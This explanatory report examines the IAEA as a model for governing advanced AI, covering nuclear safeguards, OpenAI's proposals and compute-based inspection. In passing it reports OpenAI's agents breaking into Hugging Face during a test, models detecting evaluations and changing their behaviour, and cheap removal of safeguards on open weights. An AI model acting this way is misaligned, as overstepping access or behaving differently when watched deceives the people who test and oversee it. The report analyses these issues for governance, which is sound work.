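# The IAEA as a model for international governance of advanced AI

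## What the IAEA is and who wants an equivalent for AI

OpenAI has proposed an international agency for advanced artificial intelligence similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and UN Secretary-General António Guterres has welcomed the idea. Such an agency would write common safety rules for the most capable AI models and, in the stronger versions of the proposal, send inspectors to check that developers follow them.

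The IAEA is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna with about 180 member states. Its staff help countries use nuclear technology in power stations, hospitals and farming, and they also check that nobody diverts civilian nuclear material to weapons. The help makes the checking harder, since it spreads material and skills that the inspectors then have to watch. This is an odd arrangement for an arms-control body, and it came out of a decade of diplomacy in which a much bolder scheme failed.

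### From the Baruch Plan to the NPT

The UN General Assembly's first resolution, in January 1946, created a commission on atomic energy. The United States was then the only country with the bomb. That March, the Acheson–Lilienthal report, written by advisers to the State Department including Robert Oppenheimer, rejected relying on inspection alone. A civilian nuclear programme and a weapons programme use the same mines and much the same plants, so an inspector at a national plant has to judge what its owners intend. If an international authority owned all the dangerous plants, any such plant under national control would itself be a violation, and the inspector would only have to find it.

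Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed as US delegate, proposed a version of this to the commission in June 1946. He added that violators should face certain punishment, which no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls worked. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs to come first, and he would not give up the veto. The commission approved the Baruch Plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

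President Eisenhower asked for much less in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953. He proposed that governments give some of their uranium and fissile material (the kind that can sustain a chain reaction) to a new agency, which would store it and distribute it for peaceful use. No country had to disarm or give up its plants. Both superpowers could join on those terms, and the agency's founding treaty, the Statute, came into force in July 1957. The fuel store stayed small because countries mostly bought reactors and fuel directly from suppliers. The agency instead took on the job of checking how the buyers used them.

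The IAEA's Statute requires it to enlarge the contribution of atomic energy "to peace, health and prosperity throughout the world" and to ensure, "so far as it is able", that its help is not used for any military purpose. At first, inspectors could go only where the agency had supplied something or where states had invited them, so a country that built its own reactor and mined its own uranium did not have to accept inspections.

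The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, closed most of that gap. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and each must sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which places all its nuclear material under IAEA safeguards. These are checks, mainly audits and on-site measurements, that nobody is turning the material into weapons. In return, these states get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the five recognised nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) to negotiate towards disarmament. The five accept inspection only at civilian sites they have volunteered. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The IAEA, which is thirteen years older than the NPT and not a party to it, acts as the treaty's inspector.

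A Board of Governors of 35 states makes the decisions. The outgoing Board designates 13 of them, mostly countries with advanced nuclear industries, and the General Conference, where every member has a vote, elects the other 22. The Board decides by majority, with no vetoes, whether a state has failed to comply with its safeguards agreement. It can then cut off assistance and report the case to the Security Council. The Council decides whether to impose sanctions, and its permanent members, the NPT's five nuclear powers, each have the veto that Baruch had wanted to remove.

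The IAEA cannot close a reactor or forbid a country to build one, an important limit for the comparison with AI. It publishes safety standards for reactors, but national regulators decide whether to adopt them and who gets a licence.

### What OpenAI and Guterres asked for in 2023

The best-known version of the proposal is OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, a short essay by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published on 22 May 2023. By superintelligence they meant AI systems far more capable than even human-level general AI. They thought it conceivable that AI would exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years, and they argued that because the technology might pose an existential risk, the world could not wait for something to go wrong before acting. They concluded that it would probably eventually need "something like an IAEA".

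The international agency would cover any project above a certain threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute (the processing power used to train and run models). It could inspect systems, require audits and test whether developers meet safety standards. It could also restrict how widely they deploy a model and set the level of security around it. The three authors thought the scheme might work because an outside body could track compute and energy use. Below the threshold, companies and open-source projects would carry on without licences or audits. Companies would first adopt parts of the regime voluntarily, then individual countries would adopt them, and the international agency would come last. The authors wanted the agency to focus on existential risk and leave questions such as what an AI may say to individual countries.

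An agency that can restrict deployment has a regulator's powers, which states have never given the IAEA. The essay also suggests two stronger forms of coordination. Governments could set up a joint project that absorbs many of the existing efforts, which is fairly close in spirit to Baruch's international ownership. Or the leading developers could cap the yearly growth of AI capability at the frontier, under an agreement backed by a new organisation. The essay does not explain how anyone would measure that growth.

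Guterres took up the comparison three weeks later, on 12 June 2023, at a press briefing mostly about online disinformation. A reporter asked whether the UN should bring governments together on AI. *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*, the UN's transcript of the briefing, records his reply that he would be "favourable to the idea" of an AI agency inspired by the IAEA. When asked for details, he said only member states could create such a body. He liked that the IAEA is "a very solid, knowledge-based institution" that also has some regulatory functions, "even if limited".

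Guterres put expertise first and gave regulation a smaller role. His answer included no threshold or inspectors. Later in the same briefing, he doubted that anyone could write lasting rules for a technology that moves this fast. He preferred a few red lines agreed between governments, along with codes of conduct that the parties would keep revising. OpenAI wanted its agency to concentrate on existential risk, while Guterres warned that talk of future catastrophe should not distract from the damage that digital technology was already doing. Altman had recently met the UN's senior managers, and Guterres remarked that AI developers now say they want regulation but "it's not clear what exactly some of them mean". That was a fair comment in 2023, and OpenAI's later statements have not fully clarified what it means by regulation.

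### OpenAI's proposals in 2026

Altman was still making the comparison in February 2026, when he said at a summit in India that the world may need something like an IAEA to coordinate AI internationally. Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* reports that he stressed the need for it to respond rapidly as circumstances change.

In May, hours before President Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told reporters that the company would support a global AI body led by the United States with China as a member. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) reports that Lehane likened it to the IAEA, on the grounds that the IAEA includes China and sets safety standards to prevent proliferation. This confuses the IAEA's safety standards, which are meant to prevent accidents, with its safeguards, which guard against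 weapons and give inspectors a legal right of entry. Lehane suggested building the body by connecting the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) with the AI safety institutes that other governments have set up. Linking them would not by itself give anyone the right to enter a data centre in another country. Lehane's proposal kept the comparison to the IAEA but was much vaguer about the body's powers than the 2023 proposal.

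In their June memo, *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) want an international organisation that would let the world take coordinated action, "including slowing frontier development when needed", but they don't mention the IAEA. Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expect AI that does AI research to set the pace of progress within a few years, and they think AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's own research by March 2028. They want an organisation above the developers because commercial and national rivalry makes it hard for any one developer to hold back. They don't say who would decide on a slowdown or how anyone would check that it was happening.

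Altman then took a related idea to heads of government at the G7 summit on 17 June. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) reported that AI executives there discussed an international forum, possibly under American leadership, that could set global standards for advanced models. Two weeks later Altman described the forum in the *Financial Times*. It would set standards, analyse capabilities and risks, and make the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). He also wanted it to govern the labs and restrain unsafe racing between them.

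Here the IAEA is one model among several, alongside global aviation safety rules and international financial standards. In aviation and banking, countries agree on rules and each country's own regulator applies them at home, so neither field has much that resembles a safeguards inspector. But the offer of technology to those who follow the rules is closer to Eisenhower's original bargain than anything in the 2023 essay.

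During an internal test in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This gave the company a new reason to want rules. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called on 9 September for mandatory safety requirements in American law. He also called for "compatible" international approaches, including on when development should slow or stop, but did not mention the IAEA.

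OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* followed on 21 September. It deals with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, the standards could cover how much research inside an AI company runs autonomously, which automated processes should trigger immediate human review, and how to classify and report incidents. The work would run through CAISI and national industry bodies and build on the safety institutes of ten other countries, from Kenya to Japan. Curi (2026), in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways*, adds that OpenAI wanted the incident standards to cover failures both in testing and in the real world.

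Most importantly for the IAEA comparison, OpenAI wrote that the standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements", and that each government would decide whether to put them into its own law. Constantin reports that the precedents are aviation and financial stability. In 2023 OpenAI had wanted an international authority that could restrict deployment. Three years later it still wanted binding requirements, but from Congress, with only shared measurements at the international level. This is a retreat from an international inspectorate, although it is arguably also a more realistic request.

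Two days later, Altman addressed the UN Security Council. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he called for common standards so that countries can compare evidence and verify compliance. Verifying compliance is the IAEA's purpose, so the proposal for a standards body again included an inspector's role.

On 30 November, Altman and Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safeguards improve, and developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each new threshold. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, notes that the two name no enforcer and give governments no role. The 2023 proposal for a yearly cap, by contrast, included an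 organisation to back it. However, OpenAI promises in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* to offer proposals for pacing the frontier that combine agreement among the labs with government action and international collaboration.

### Four bodies with one name

People have thus used "an IAEA for AI" to mean at least four different bodies. A single agency could combine them, as the IAEA combines three, but they would require very different things of member states.

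| Body | What it would do | Does the IAEA do this? | Where the idea appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards body | Write common tests, risk measures and incident categories for governments to adopt | Yes, for reactor safety | Lehane's plan of May 2026; OpenAI in September 2026 |
| Inspectorate | Check on site, or with instruments, that developers do what they have declared | Yes, through safeguards | OpenAI in 2023 |
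| Body that can halt development | Make developers slow down, stop or hold back a model | No | Altman and Pachocki; in part OpenAI in 2023 |
| Body that shares benefits | Give members the technology if they follow the rules | Yes, through technical assistance | Altman's article, as SiliconANGLE reports it |

Guterres's knowledge-based institution with limited regulatory functions is closest to the standards body. A standards body is the easiest of the four to set up, because governments can ignore standards they dislike. An inspectorate is much harder, because states have to let foreign inspectors into places they would rather keep closed.

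The IAEA is not a precedent for a body that can halt AI development. The closest nuclear equivalent is the Baruch Plan, which proposed an international authority over dangerous nuclear facilities and punishments that no great power could veto. Anyone who cites the IAEA's success in support of such a body is citing the weaker agency that governments created after they failed to agree on that plan.

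Benefit sharing gives states a reason to join, but it carries the same risk as in 1957, that they will misuse the technology they receive. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. An AI agency that shared advanced models would have to decide which ones are safe to share, and with whom.

### The argument in six premises

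The inspectorate is the version that leans hardest on the nuclear analogy. A standards body could manage without most of what follows, and a body with the power to halt development would need all of it and more. The case for inspecting AI as the IAEA inspects nuclear material rests on six premises:

1. Advanced AI needs a scarce physical input that inspectors can count.
2. Inspectors can tell permitted uses of that input from forbidden ones.
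3. Inspectors can examine the sites without exposing commercial or military secrets.
4. States would accept inspection in return for something they want.
5. Violations that inspectors detect would have consequences for the violator.
6. Governments could build the agency before the systems it is meant to control arrive.

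## How nuclear inspection works, and how the IAEA uses AI

An IAEA inspection is mostly an audit. The state declares what nuclear material it has, plant operators keep records of it, and inspectors compare the records with what they can count, weigh and measure. The part that is more like a search for hidden activity is newer and weaker, and states agreed to it only after Iraq had hidden such activity from inspectors.

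### Declarations and design checks

Comprehensive safeguards agreements follow a standard text, INFCIRC/153, which the Board of Governors approved in 1971. The state first reports all its nuclear material to the IAEA and then reports every change: imports, exports, transfers between plants, losses, and the plutonium its reactors produce. It has to run a national accounting system to do this. Operators and national authorities therefore do most of the counting, and the IAEA checks their work.

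The state also fills in a questionnaire on each plant, covering the layout, the route the material takes and how the operator measures it. Before 1992, a government could submit this information as late as 180 days before material arrived at a new plant. The Board now wants it as soon as the government decides to build. Inspectors compare the finished building with the drawings and have the right to check again until the plant is decommissioned. If the operator added a pipe that isn't on the drawings, measurements at the declared points would miss any material that flowed through it.

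The agency uses the drawings to divide the plant into accounting areas and pick the points where it will measure. The IAEA's Safeguards Glossary (2022) quotes a provision that lets the agency, if the state asks, draw a separate area around a process step that involves commercial secrets. Inspectors can then measure the material that enters and leaves this area without watching the process, because any material that went in and hasn't come out must still be there.

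### Significant quantities and deadlines

The system's basic unit is the significant quantity, roughly the amount of nuclear material at which the IAEA cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. It differs from a critical mass because it allows for material lost in processing.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb components | Goal for detecting a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
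| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from oxide | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | Same as plutonium | One month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 8 kg or 25 kg, as above | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched, natural or depleted uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 (or 10 tonnes of natural or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium) | 3–12 months | One year |

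The detection goals come from the 2001 edition of the IAEA glossary. They roughly follow the conversion times, which assume that a state has already built its secret workshops and tested everything except the nuclear material. The two match least closely for the most dangerous material. A well-prepared state could turn plutonium metal into components in ten days, while the agency aims to detect the loss within a month. The agency may also accept longer delays in states where it has found no sign of undeclared activity.

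### What the books can and cannot show

The operator periodically measures everything in an accounting area and closes the books, typically once a year. The difference between what the books show and what is physically there is the "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

MUF = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

At a power reactor, the material comes as separate fuel assemblies that inspectors can count, so material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero. Material is much harder to account for at plants that handle powders and liquids. Every measurement has an error and some material sticks to the equipment, so MUF is rarely zero even if everyone is honest. The IAEA expects an error of about 0.2% at a uranium enrichment plant, 1% at a reprocessing plant (which dissolves spent fuel to extract the plutonium), and 25% at a waste store.

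For example, if a reprocessing plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year with a 1% measurement error, one standard deviation is 80 kg. If the IAEA accepts a false alarm one time in twenty, it has to set the alarm at 1.645 standard deviations, or about 132 kg. But a real loss of 132 kg would set off the alarm only half the time, because the error is as likely to hide part of the loss as to exaggerate it. For the alarm to catch a loss 95% of the time, the loss has to be another 1.645 standard deviations larger, or about 3.3 in total. That is 264 kg, or 33 significant quantities.

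This alarm would go off about 6% of the time if someone stole 8 kg, enough for a bomb, compared with 5% of the time when nobody has taken anything.

If the operator calculated the material balance every month, each balance would cover a twelfth of the plutonium, and with the same 1% error the smallest detectable loss would fall to about 22 kg. That is still nearly three significant quantities. The operator would also have to keep interrupting production, and a thief could avoid detection by taking a little each month.

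Measurement error is also a problem at real plants. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, cites an estimate by Marvin Miller of MIT for the Rokkasho reprocessing plant in Japan. With yearly stocktaking, more than 246 kg of plutonium would have to go missing before the IAEA could be 95% sure that the cause was not measurement error. The agency once had a relaxed detection goal based on what its measurements could achieve, but later dropped it. Lyman, a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, suggests that one could see this as a way to hide how poor the measurements were.

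He also describes two cases in which the accounts did show a gap. At a plutonium fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, MUF had reached about 69 kg by 1994, apparently because powder had collected inside the sealed boxes used to handle it. The IAEA wanted the operator to cut the boxes open and measure the powder. The operator resisted until an American campaign group made the discrepancy public. It then spent $100 million on cleaning and new equipment, and by late 1996 it had reduced the figure to below 10 kg. At the Thorp plant in Britain, a leak of solution containing some 190 kg of plutonium went unnoticed for eight months, though the accounting staff spotted it before the safety instruments did. Neither case turned out to be a diversion, but a real one might have gone unnoticed or unexplained for just as long.

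### Seals, cameras and visits

Accounting records alone cannot safeguard a large plant, so inspectors also monitor the routes by which nuclear material could leave. A seal on a container shows whether anyone has opened it since the last visit. Cameras record movements around fuel ponds and doorways, and radiation detectors register nuclear material passing through a gate. Many of these instruments send encrypted data to the agency remotely, along with signals that reveal faults or tampering.

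Seals and cameras mainly save inspectors from measuring the same thing twice. If a reactor core has stayed under seal, inspectors can accept last year's count and wait until the operator next opens the core. A broken seal does not show that material is missing, but inspectors have to check again. At a reprocessing plant, the instruments also make it harder to remove plutonium by an unusual route, which the accounts might never reveal. This effect is hard to quantify, because the IAEA can calculate a detection probability for accountancy but has no equally clean calculation for a camera.

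The main inspection comes when the operator closes its accounts of nuclear material, with shorter visits in between to meet the deadlines. Inspectors compare the plant's records with the state's reports and pick items at random from the operator's list. They count and weigh the items, measure their radiation, and send small samples to the IAEA's laboratories for chemical analysis. A container might be empty, half empty or short by a few grams, and each of these takes a more precise measurement to detect than the one before. Inspectors also have to consider that a fuel assembly may be a dummy, or that the operator may have borrowed material from another plant for the inspection.

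All this assumes that the inspectors are at the right site.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq had joined the NPT and accepted comprehensive safeguards. Inspectors visited its declared facilities through the 1980s and found the declared material largely in order. After the 1991 Gulf War, a Security Council resolution gave inspectors far wider powers, and they uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, the nuclear research centre near Baghdad, in buildings that the regular inspectors had not been shown on their visits.

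The audit did what it was designed to do, which was to check that declared material was still where it should be. It offered almost no protection against a state that hid a second programme. The agreements allowed special inspections at other locations, but the agency had not used them to look for hidden plants. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) treat 1991 as a dividing line in the history of safeguards, and the changes that followed were large.

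In 1993 the IAEA started a reform programme to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct. It could introduce some measures under the existing agreements, such as taking environmental samples at places inspectors already visited. Others needed new legal authority, so the Board approved the Model Additional Protocol (INFCIRC/540) in May 1997.

A state with an Additional Protocol has to declare its uranium and plutonium, as well as nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, factories that make centrifuge parts, uranium mines, exports of specialised equipment and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors have no general right to search the country, but they can ask for access at 24 hours' notice, or at two hours' notice for a building on a site they are already visiting. The state can cover sensitive equipment during the visit, as long as the inspectors can still answer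 the question that prompted it.

The most useful new tool is a cotton cloth that inspectors wipe over equipment and walls, which laboratories then check for particles of uranium or plutonium about a thousandth of a millimetre across. The mix of isotopes in a single particle can reveal that a plant enriched uranium further than its operator declared, even if it did so years earlier. Because the method is so sensitive, inspectors work in pairs, with one handling the cloth and the other everything else. They may also swipe their own hands and clothes first in case they have brought particles from another plant. Satellite images can show changes at places inspectors have not visited, such as a new building or power line that the declaration does not explain.

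The Additional Protocol is voluntary, so the most worrying states can decline the most intrusive inspections, as Rost (2026) points out in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*. According to Lyman, the IAEA's own head of safeguards had conceded that even the extra powers it gives inspectors would not be enough to find every undeclared activity.

### The yearly verdict and the IAEA's resources

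Each year the IAEA draws a conclusion about each state, partly by working out how that state could obtain one significant quantity of nuclear material. For example, a state could divert spent fuel, secretly reprocess it at a declared plant and turn it into metal elsewhere. The agency plans its checks around such steps.

For a state with only a comprehensive agreement, the IAEA can usually conclude only that declared material stayed in peaceful use. If the state also has an Additional Protocol, the agency can draw what it calls the broader conclusion, that all the state's nuclear material stayed in peaceful use. To do so, it must have found no indication of diversion, undeclared production at declared sites, or undeclared activity anywhere in the country. This is weaker than proof that none occurred, but Iraq showed why the agency needs to look for undeclared activity.

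According to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), which responds to the IAEA's report for 2025, the agency has drawn the broader conclusion for 75 states and is still evaluating another 63 that have both agreements in force. It did not draw the broader conclusion for Ukraine, because the war keeps inspectors from some of the country's declared material. For material at several Iranian facilities, the agency could not draw any conclusion.

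The IAEA also draws no safeguards conclusion for some states with very small nuclear programmes. States with little or no nuclear material can sign a small quantities protocol, and the original version excuses them from inspections. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that this left 15 of 190 states without a conclusion that year. The Board decided in 2005 to replace the original version, and two decades later the IAEA told its General Conference that it could no longer draw conclusions for the states still using it. Most of these states may pose little risk, but the loophole has stayed open this long because closing it requires each state's consent.

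The agency does this work with fairly modest means. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) lists the agency's figures for 2025: nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 states, nearly 1,000 samples, nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, more than 24,000 verified seals and more than 2,800 commercial satellite images. In 2023, inspectors spent over 14,000 calendar days in the field at more than 1,300 facilities and other locations, according to Nuclear Engineering International. That averages about eleven days per location, though a reprocessing plant needs far more than a hospital with a little uranium.

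The IAEA has roughly 2,500 staff. Its regular budget has been a little over €400 million in recent years, and more than a third of that goes to safeguards. The regular budget pays for inspections, but the IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* says that improvements to safeguards equipment and methods increasingly depend on voluntary contributions. The agency therefore relies on some of the states it inspects to help pay for these improvements.

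### The IAEA's own work on AI

The cameras produce a large amount of footage, and nearly all of it shows nothing happening. The IAEA is developing machine-learning tools to pick out the important images, such as those in which a fuel container moves, so that inspectors can concentrate on them. Satellite images and other safeguards data need similar sorting. Missing a container movement is a more serious error than raising a false alarm, because the movement could be the diversion the camera was there to detect, while a false alarm takes an analyst only a few minutes to check.

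Some of the IAEA's automation is simpler. One type of system compares an operator's declarations with instrument records in near real time, so it can confirm that they agree before the operator does something hard to reverse, such as welding shut a canister of spent fuel.

Director General Rafael Grossi seems comfortable with AI as an assistant. Asked whether he would use it in office, he said he would, but that a human must make the final decision, according to *Гросси призвал при развитии ИИ оставить решения за человеком* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti.

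Outside safeguards, the IAEA has started research projects on AI in areas including human health, is developing tools to analyse reactor designs, and has issued guidelines on using generative AI. It is also interested in AI companies as customers for nuclear power, since data centres need a lot of steady electricity. It held its first *International Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Energy* in Vienna on 3–4 December 2025. The event page lists two aims: powering data centres with nuclear energy and using AI to make the nuclear industry more innovative and efficient.

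Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA hosts first AI nuclear symposium* reports that 252 organisations registered, including 23 nuclear operators, 29 regulators and 13 AI and technology companies, and that Google and Oracle attended. The label "Atoms for Algorithms", used in Balkan Green Energy News' *IAEA hosts landmark symposium* (2025), borrows from Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech, but it describes an ordinary commercial deal in which the nuclear industry would sell electricity and buy software. According to the IAEA's flyer, the symposium's results would contribute to a framework for integrating AI "in the nuclear domain", which covers how reactor operators use AI but not how anyone develops it.

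The IAEA uses AI but does not regulate it. Its Statute confines safeguards to nuclear materials, equipment and facilities and to states' activities "in the field of atomic energy". An inspector who found a data centre next to a reactor would have no authority to ask what models were being trained there. To give the agency that authority, member states would have to amend the Statute or write a new treaty, and hire a largely different staff.

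Grossi has not sought a role in governing AI. In July 2026 he told RIA Novosti that he was no great supporter of what some people call AI governance. He said algorithms were so complex that it was almost impossible to grasp what was happening in Russia, China and the United States, and asked how anyone could pretend to govern it all together. He preferred a practical approach, based on some common criteria and on working with the leading companies to obtain certain minimum guarantees. He added that he was generally optimistic about AI.

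The headline of RIA Novosti's *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026), which describes Grossi as opposing global control of AI, is stronger than the remarks the article quotes. The common criteria and minimum guarantees he mentions would fit a standards body quite well. His model for working with companies was the IAEA's relationship with Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation. But Russia, as a recognised nuclear power, decides which of its civilian sites to open to the IAEA.

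## Whether advanced AI can be inspected like nuclear material

An AI inspectorate would need something to count, and the usual candidate is the specialised chips that developers use to train models. Chips are in some ways easier to track than nuclear material. But the number of chips needed for a given capability keeps falling, and a trained model is a file that anyone with access can copy.

### Chips, uranium and software

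A handful of companies make the world's most advanced AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the Dutch firm ASML builds the machines that print them, TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all the processors, and three companies make the fast memory. Nuclear equipment has many more suppliers. Each of the dual-use goods under nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, compared with one to three at many steps in the AI supply chain, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024). Inspectors at a few factories could therefore record nearly every new AI chip before it reached a buyer.

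Chips also go out of date within a few years, so a hidden stock loses much of its value, whereas plutonium from the 1960s would still work in a bomb.

The main objection to inspecting AI like nuclear material is that AI itself is software. Nuclear weapons need particular materials, and inspectors can find tiny traces of them. Afina and Lewis (2023) argue in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* that there is no equivalent for a general-purpose technology that developers increasingly release to everyone. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) attributes a similar objection to Ian Stewart, a non-proliferation specialist, that AI is digital and hard to detect.

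Belfield replies that this is true of the trained model but not of the training, which takes costly equipment and a great deal of electricity. He compares a training run to enriching uranium in centrifuges, a process that inspectors can monitor. This is a good answer, but it means inspectors have to catch a dangerous model before or during training. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but only a few to run. The weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. If a state promised to delete such a model, other states could not confirm that no copy survived, whereas they could at least weigh any plutonium it handed over and compare the amount with its records.

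Some developers publish their models' weights. By 2025 Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, as Gomes reports in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), and people can run compressed versions of some of them on home computers. Developers cannot recall or patch a model once its weights are public, as Ansari points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Safeguards added after training are easy to remove. Gomes cites an experiment in which ten training examples, costing less than 20 cents, were enough to compromise them.

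Capability can also spread through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Ansari describes a loophole in which a developer trains a "teacher" model above a compute threshold, never releases it, and uses it to produce a marketable model that stays below the threshold. A rival could also distil a model it can access only as a paying customer. Even a perfect register of chips would not reveal this transfer, because it happens through the model's answers to the customer's questions.

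The register would not be perfect either. Gomes describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in eight months, using false shipping papers, before American prosecutors broke it up. At roughly $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips. Whether 5,000 missing chips matter depends on how many a dangerous training run needs.

### The shrinking significant quantity

Suppose an agreement requires a licence for any training run above 10^26 FLOP, a figure that several governments have used or considered as a threshold. A chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, about what an Nvidia H100 manages in practice, runs for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds:

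chips needed = 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 32,000

A site of that size draws about 32 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect sites that draw about 10 megawatts or more, equivalent to 10,000 such chips, so inspectors should be able to find this one.

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If the compute needed halves every eight months, it falls to an eighth in two years, and about 4,000 chips would then be enough to train an equally capable model. A site with that many chips would draw about 4 megawatts, and satellites may miss it. The smugglers in Gomes's example moved more than 4,000 chips.

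The eight-month figure comes from a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues, which *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) restates as a 2.83-fold fall per year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates about 3.5-fold from the length of tasks that models can complete. In August 2026, Barnett gave a range of 3-fold to 60-fold, so the eight-month figure implies a slightly slower fall than the low end of his range.

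| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Halving time | Chips needed after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2.83-fold | 8 months | 4,000 |
| Barnett, low end | 3-fold | 7.6 months | 3,600 |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon* | 3.5-fold | 6.6 months | 2,600 |
| Barnett, high end | 60-fold | 2 months | 9 |

The nine-chip figure is too uncertain to plan around, because it extrapolates the top rate over two years. The number of chips needed might also fall more slowly under an agreement. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* argues that much of the measured efficiency gain may come from developers using more and more compute, rather than from a steady supply of new ideas. If so, a cap on training runs would also slow the efficiency gains. AI systems that do AI research would tend to speed them up.

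The nuclear threshold hardly changes. The IAEA's significant quantity of plutonium is 8 kg, and the Nagasaki bomb used about 6 kg. Better designs can use somewhat less, but physics prevents anyone from halving the amount every eight months. An AI agency would have to keep lowering its threshold, which would give it more sites to monitor each time. Belfield acknowledges that his proposals would be much less attractive if algorithms improved significantly or developers learned to spread training over many sites. Both are happening, although distributed training is still well behind the frontier. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections.

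Inspectors would also start without a complete inventory. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which it could trace 15.7 million to the company that owns them. Hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. The 32,000 chips in the example are 0.16% of the total. Inspectors can count chips exactly because they are separate items, unlike the nuclear material in a reprocessing plant, but they would have difficulty finding the building that houses them.

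Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that detecting hidden chips is the first check to fail as the threshold falls, while tracking new chips and monitoring declared sites hold up much better. If an agency recorded every new chip from the start, it would miss only chips sold earlier, which age. Counting chips is therefore feasible for now, and would work better the sooner it began. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) adds that the concentration of suppliers is temporary, because Chinese firms have strong incentives to catch up.

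### Telling permitted use from forbidden use

Inspectors can measure whether a uranium sample is above or below 20% uranium-235, and the sample can't behave differently when tested, as an AI model might. AI inspectors have no such measurement. They would have to infer from tests whether a model could, for example, help someone make a dangerous virus, and they would also need to agree on what to test for. Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, objected that nobody had established how AI would cause a catastrophe. OpenAI's agents have since broken into Hugging Face, which gives inspectors one concrete danger to test for, but there are others.

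Regulators have so far used training compute as a substitute for testing models for danger. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) defends this because tests miss dangers nobody has thought of, while inspectors can act on a developer's compute before the model exists. To keep up with better algorithms, the paper suggests adjusting the compute threshold whenever a model matches earlier test results with less compute. The threshold would then depend partly on the tests it was meant to replace, although broad tests of ability are easier to design than tests for every possible danger.

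Rost sees a deeper problem in the expertise that testing a model requires. An IAEA inspector can weigh a container of plutonium without knowing how to build a bomb. But someone who tests whether a model can plan a sophisticated cyberattack has to draw out its best performance and recognise it. If the model is better at the task than the tester, it may fail only because the tester prompted it badly. Tests can therefore show that a model has a capability but cannot prove that it lacks one. Rost also cites research in which models recognised with up to 80% accuracy that they were being evaluated, and says that frontier models adjust their behaviour when they notice.

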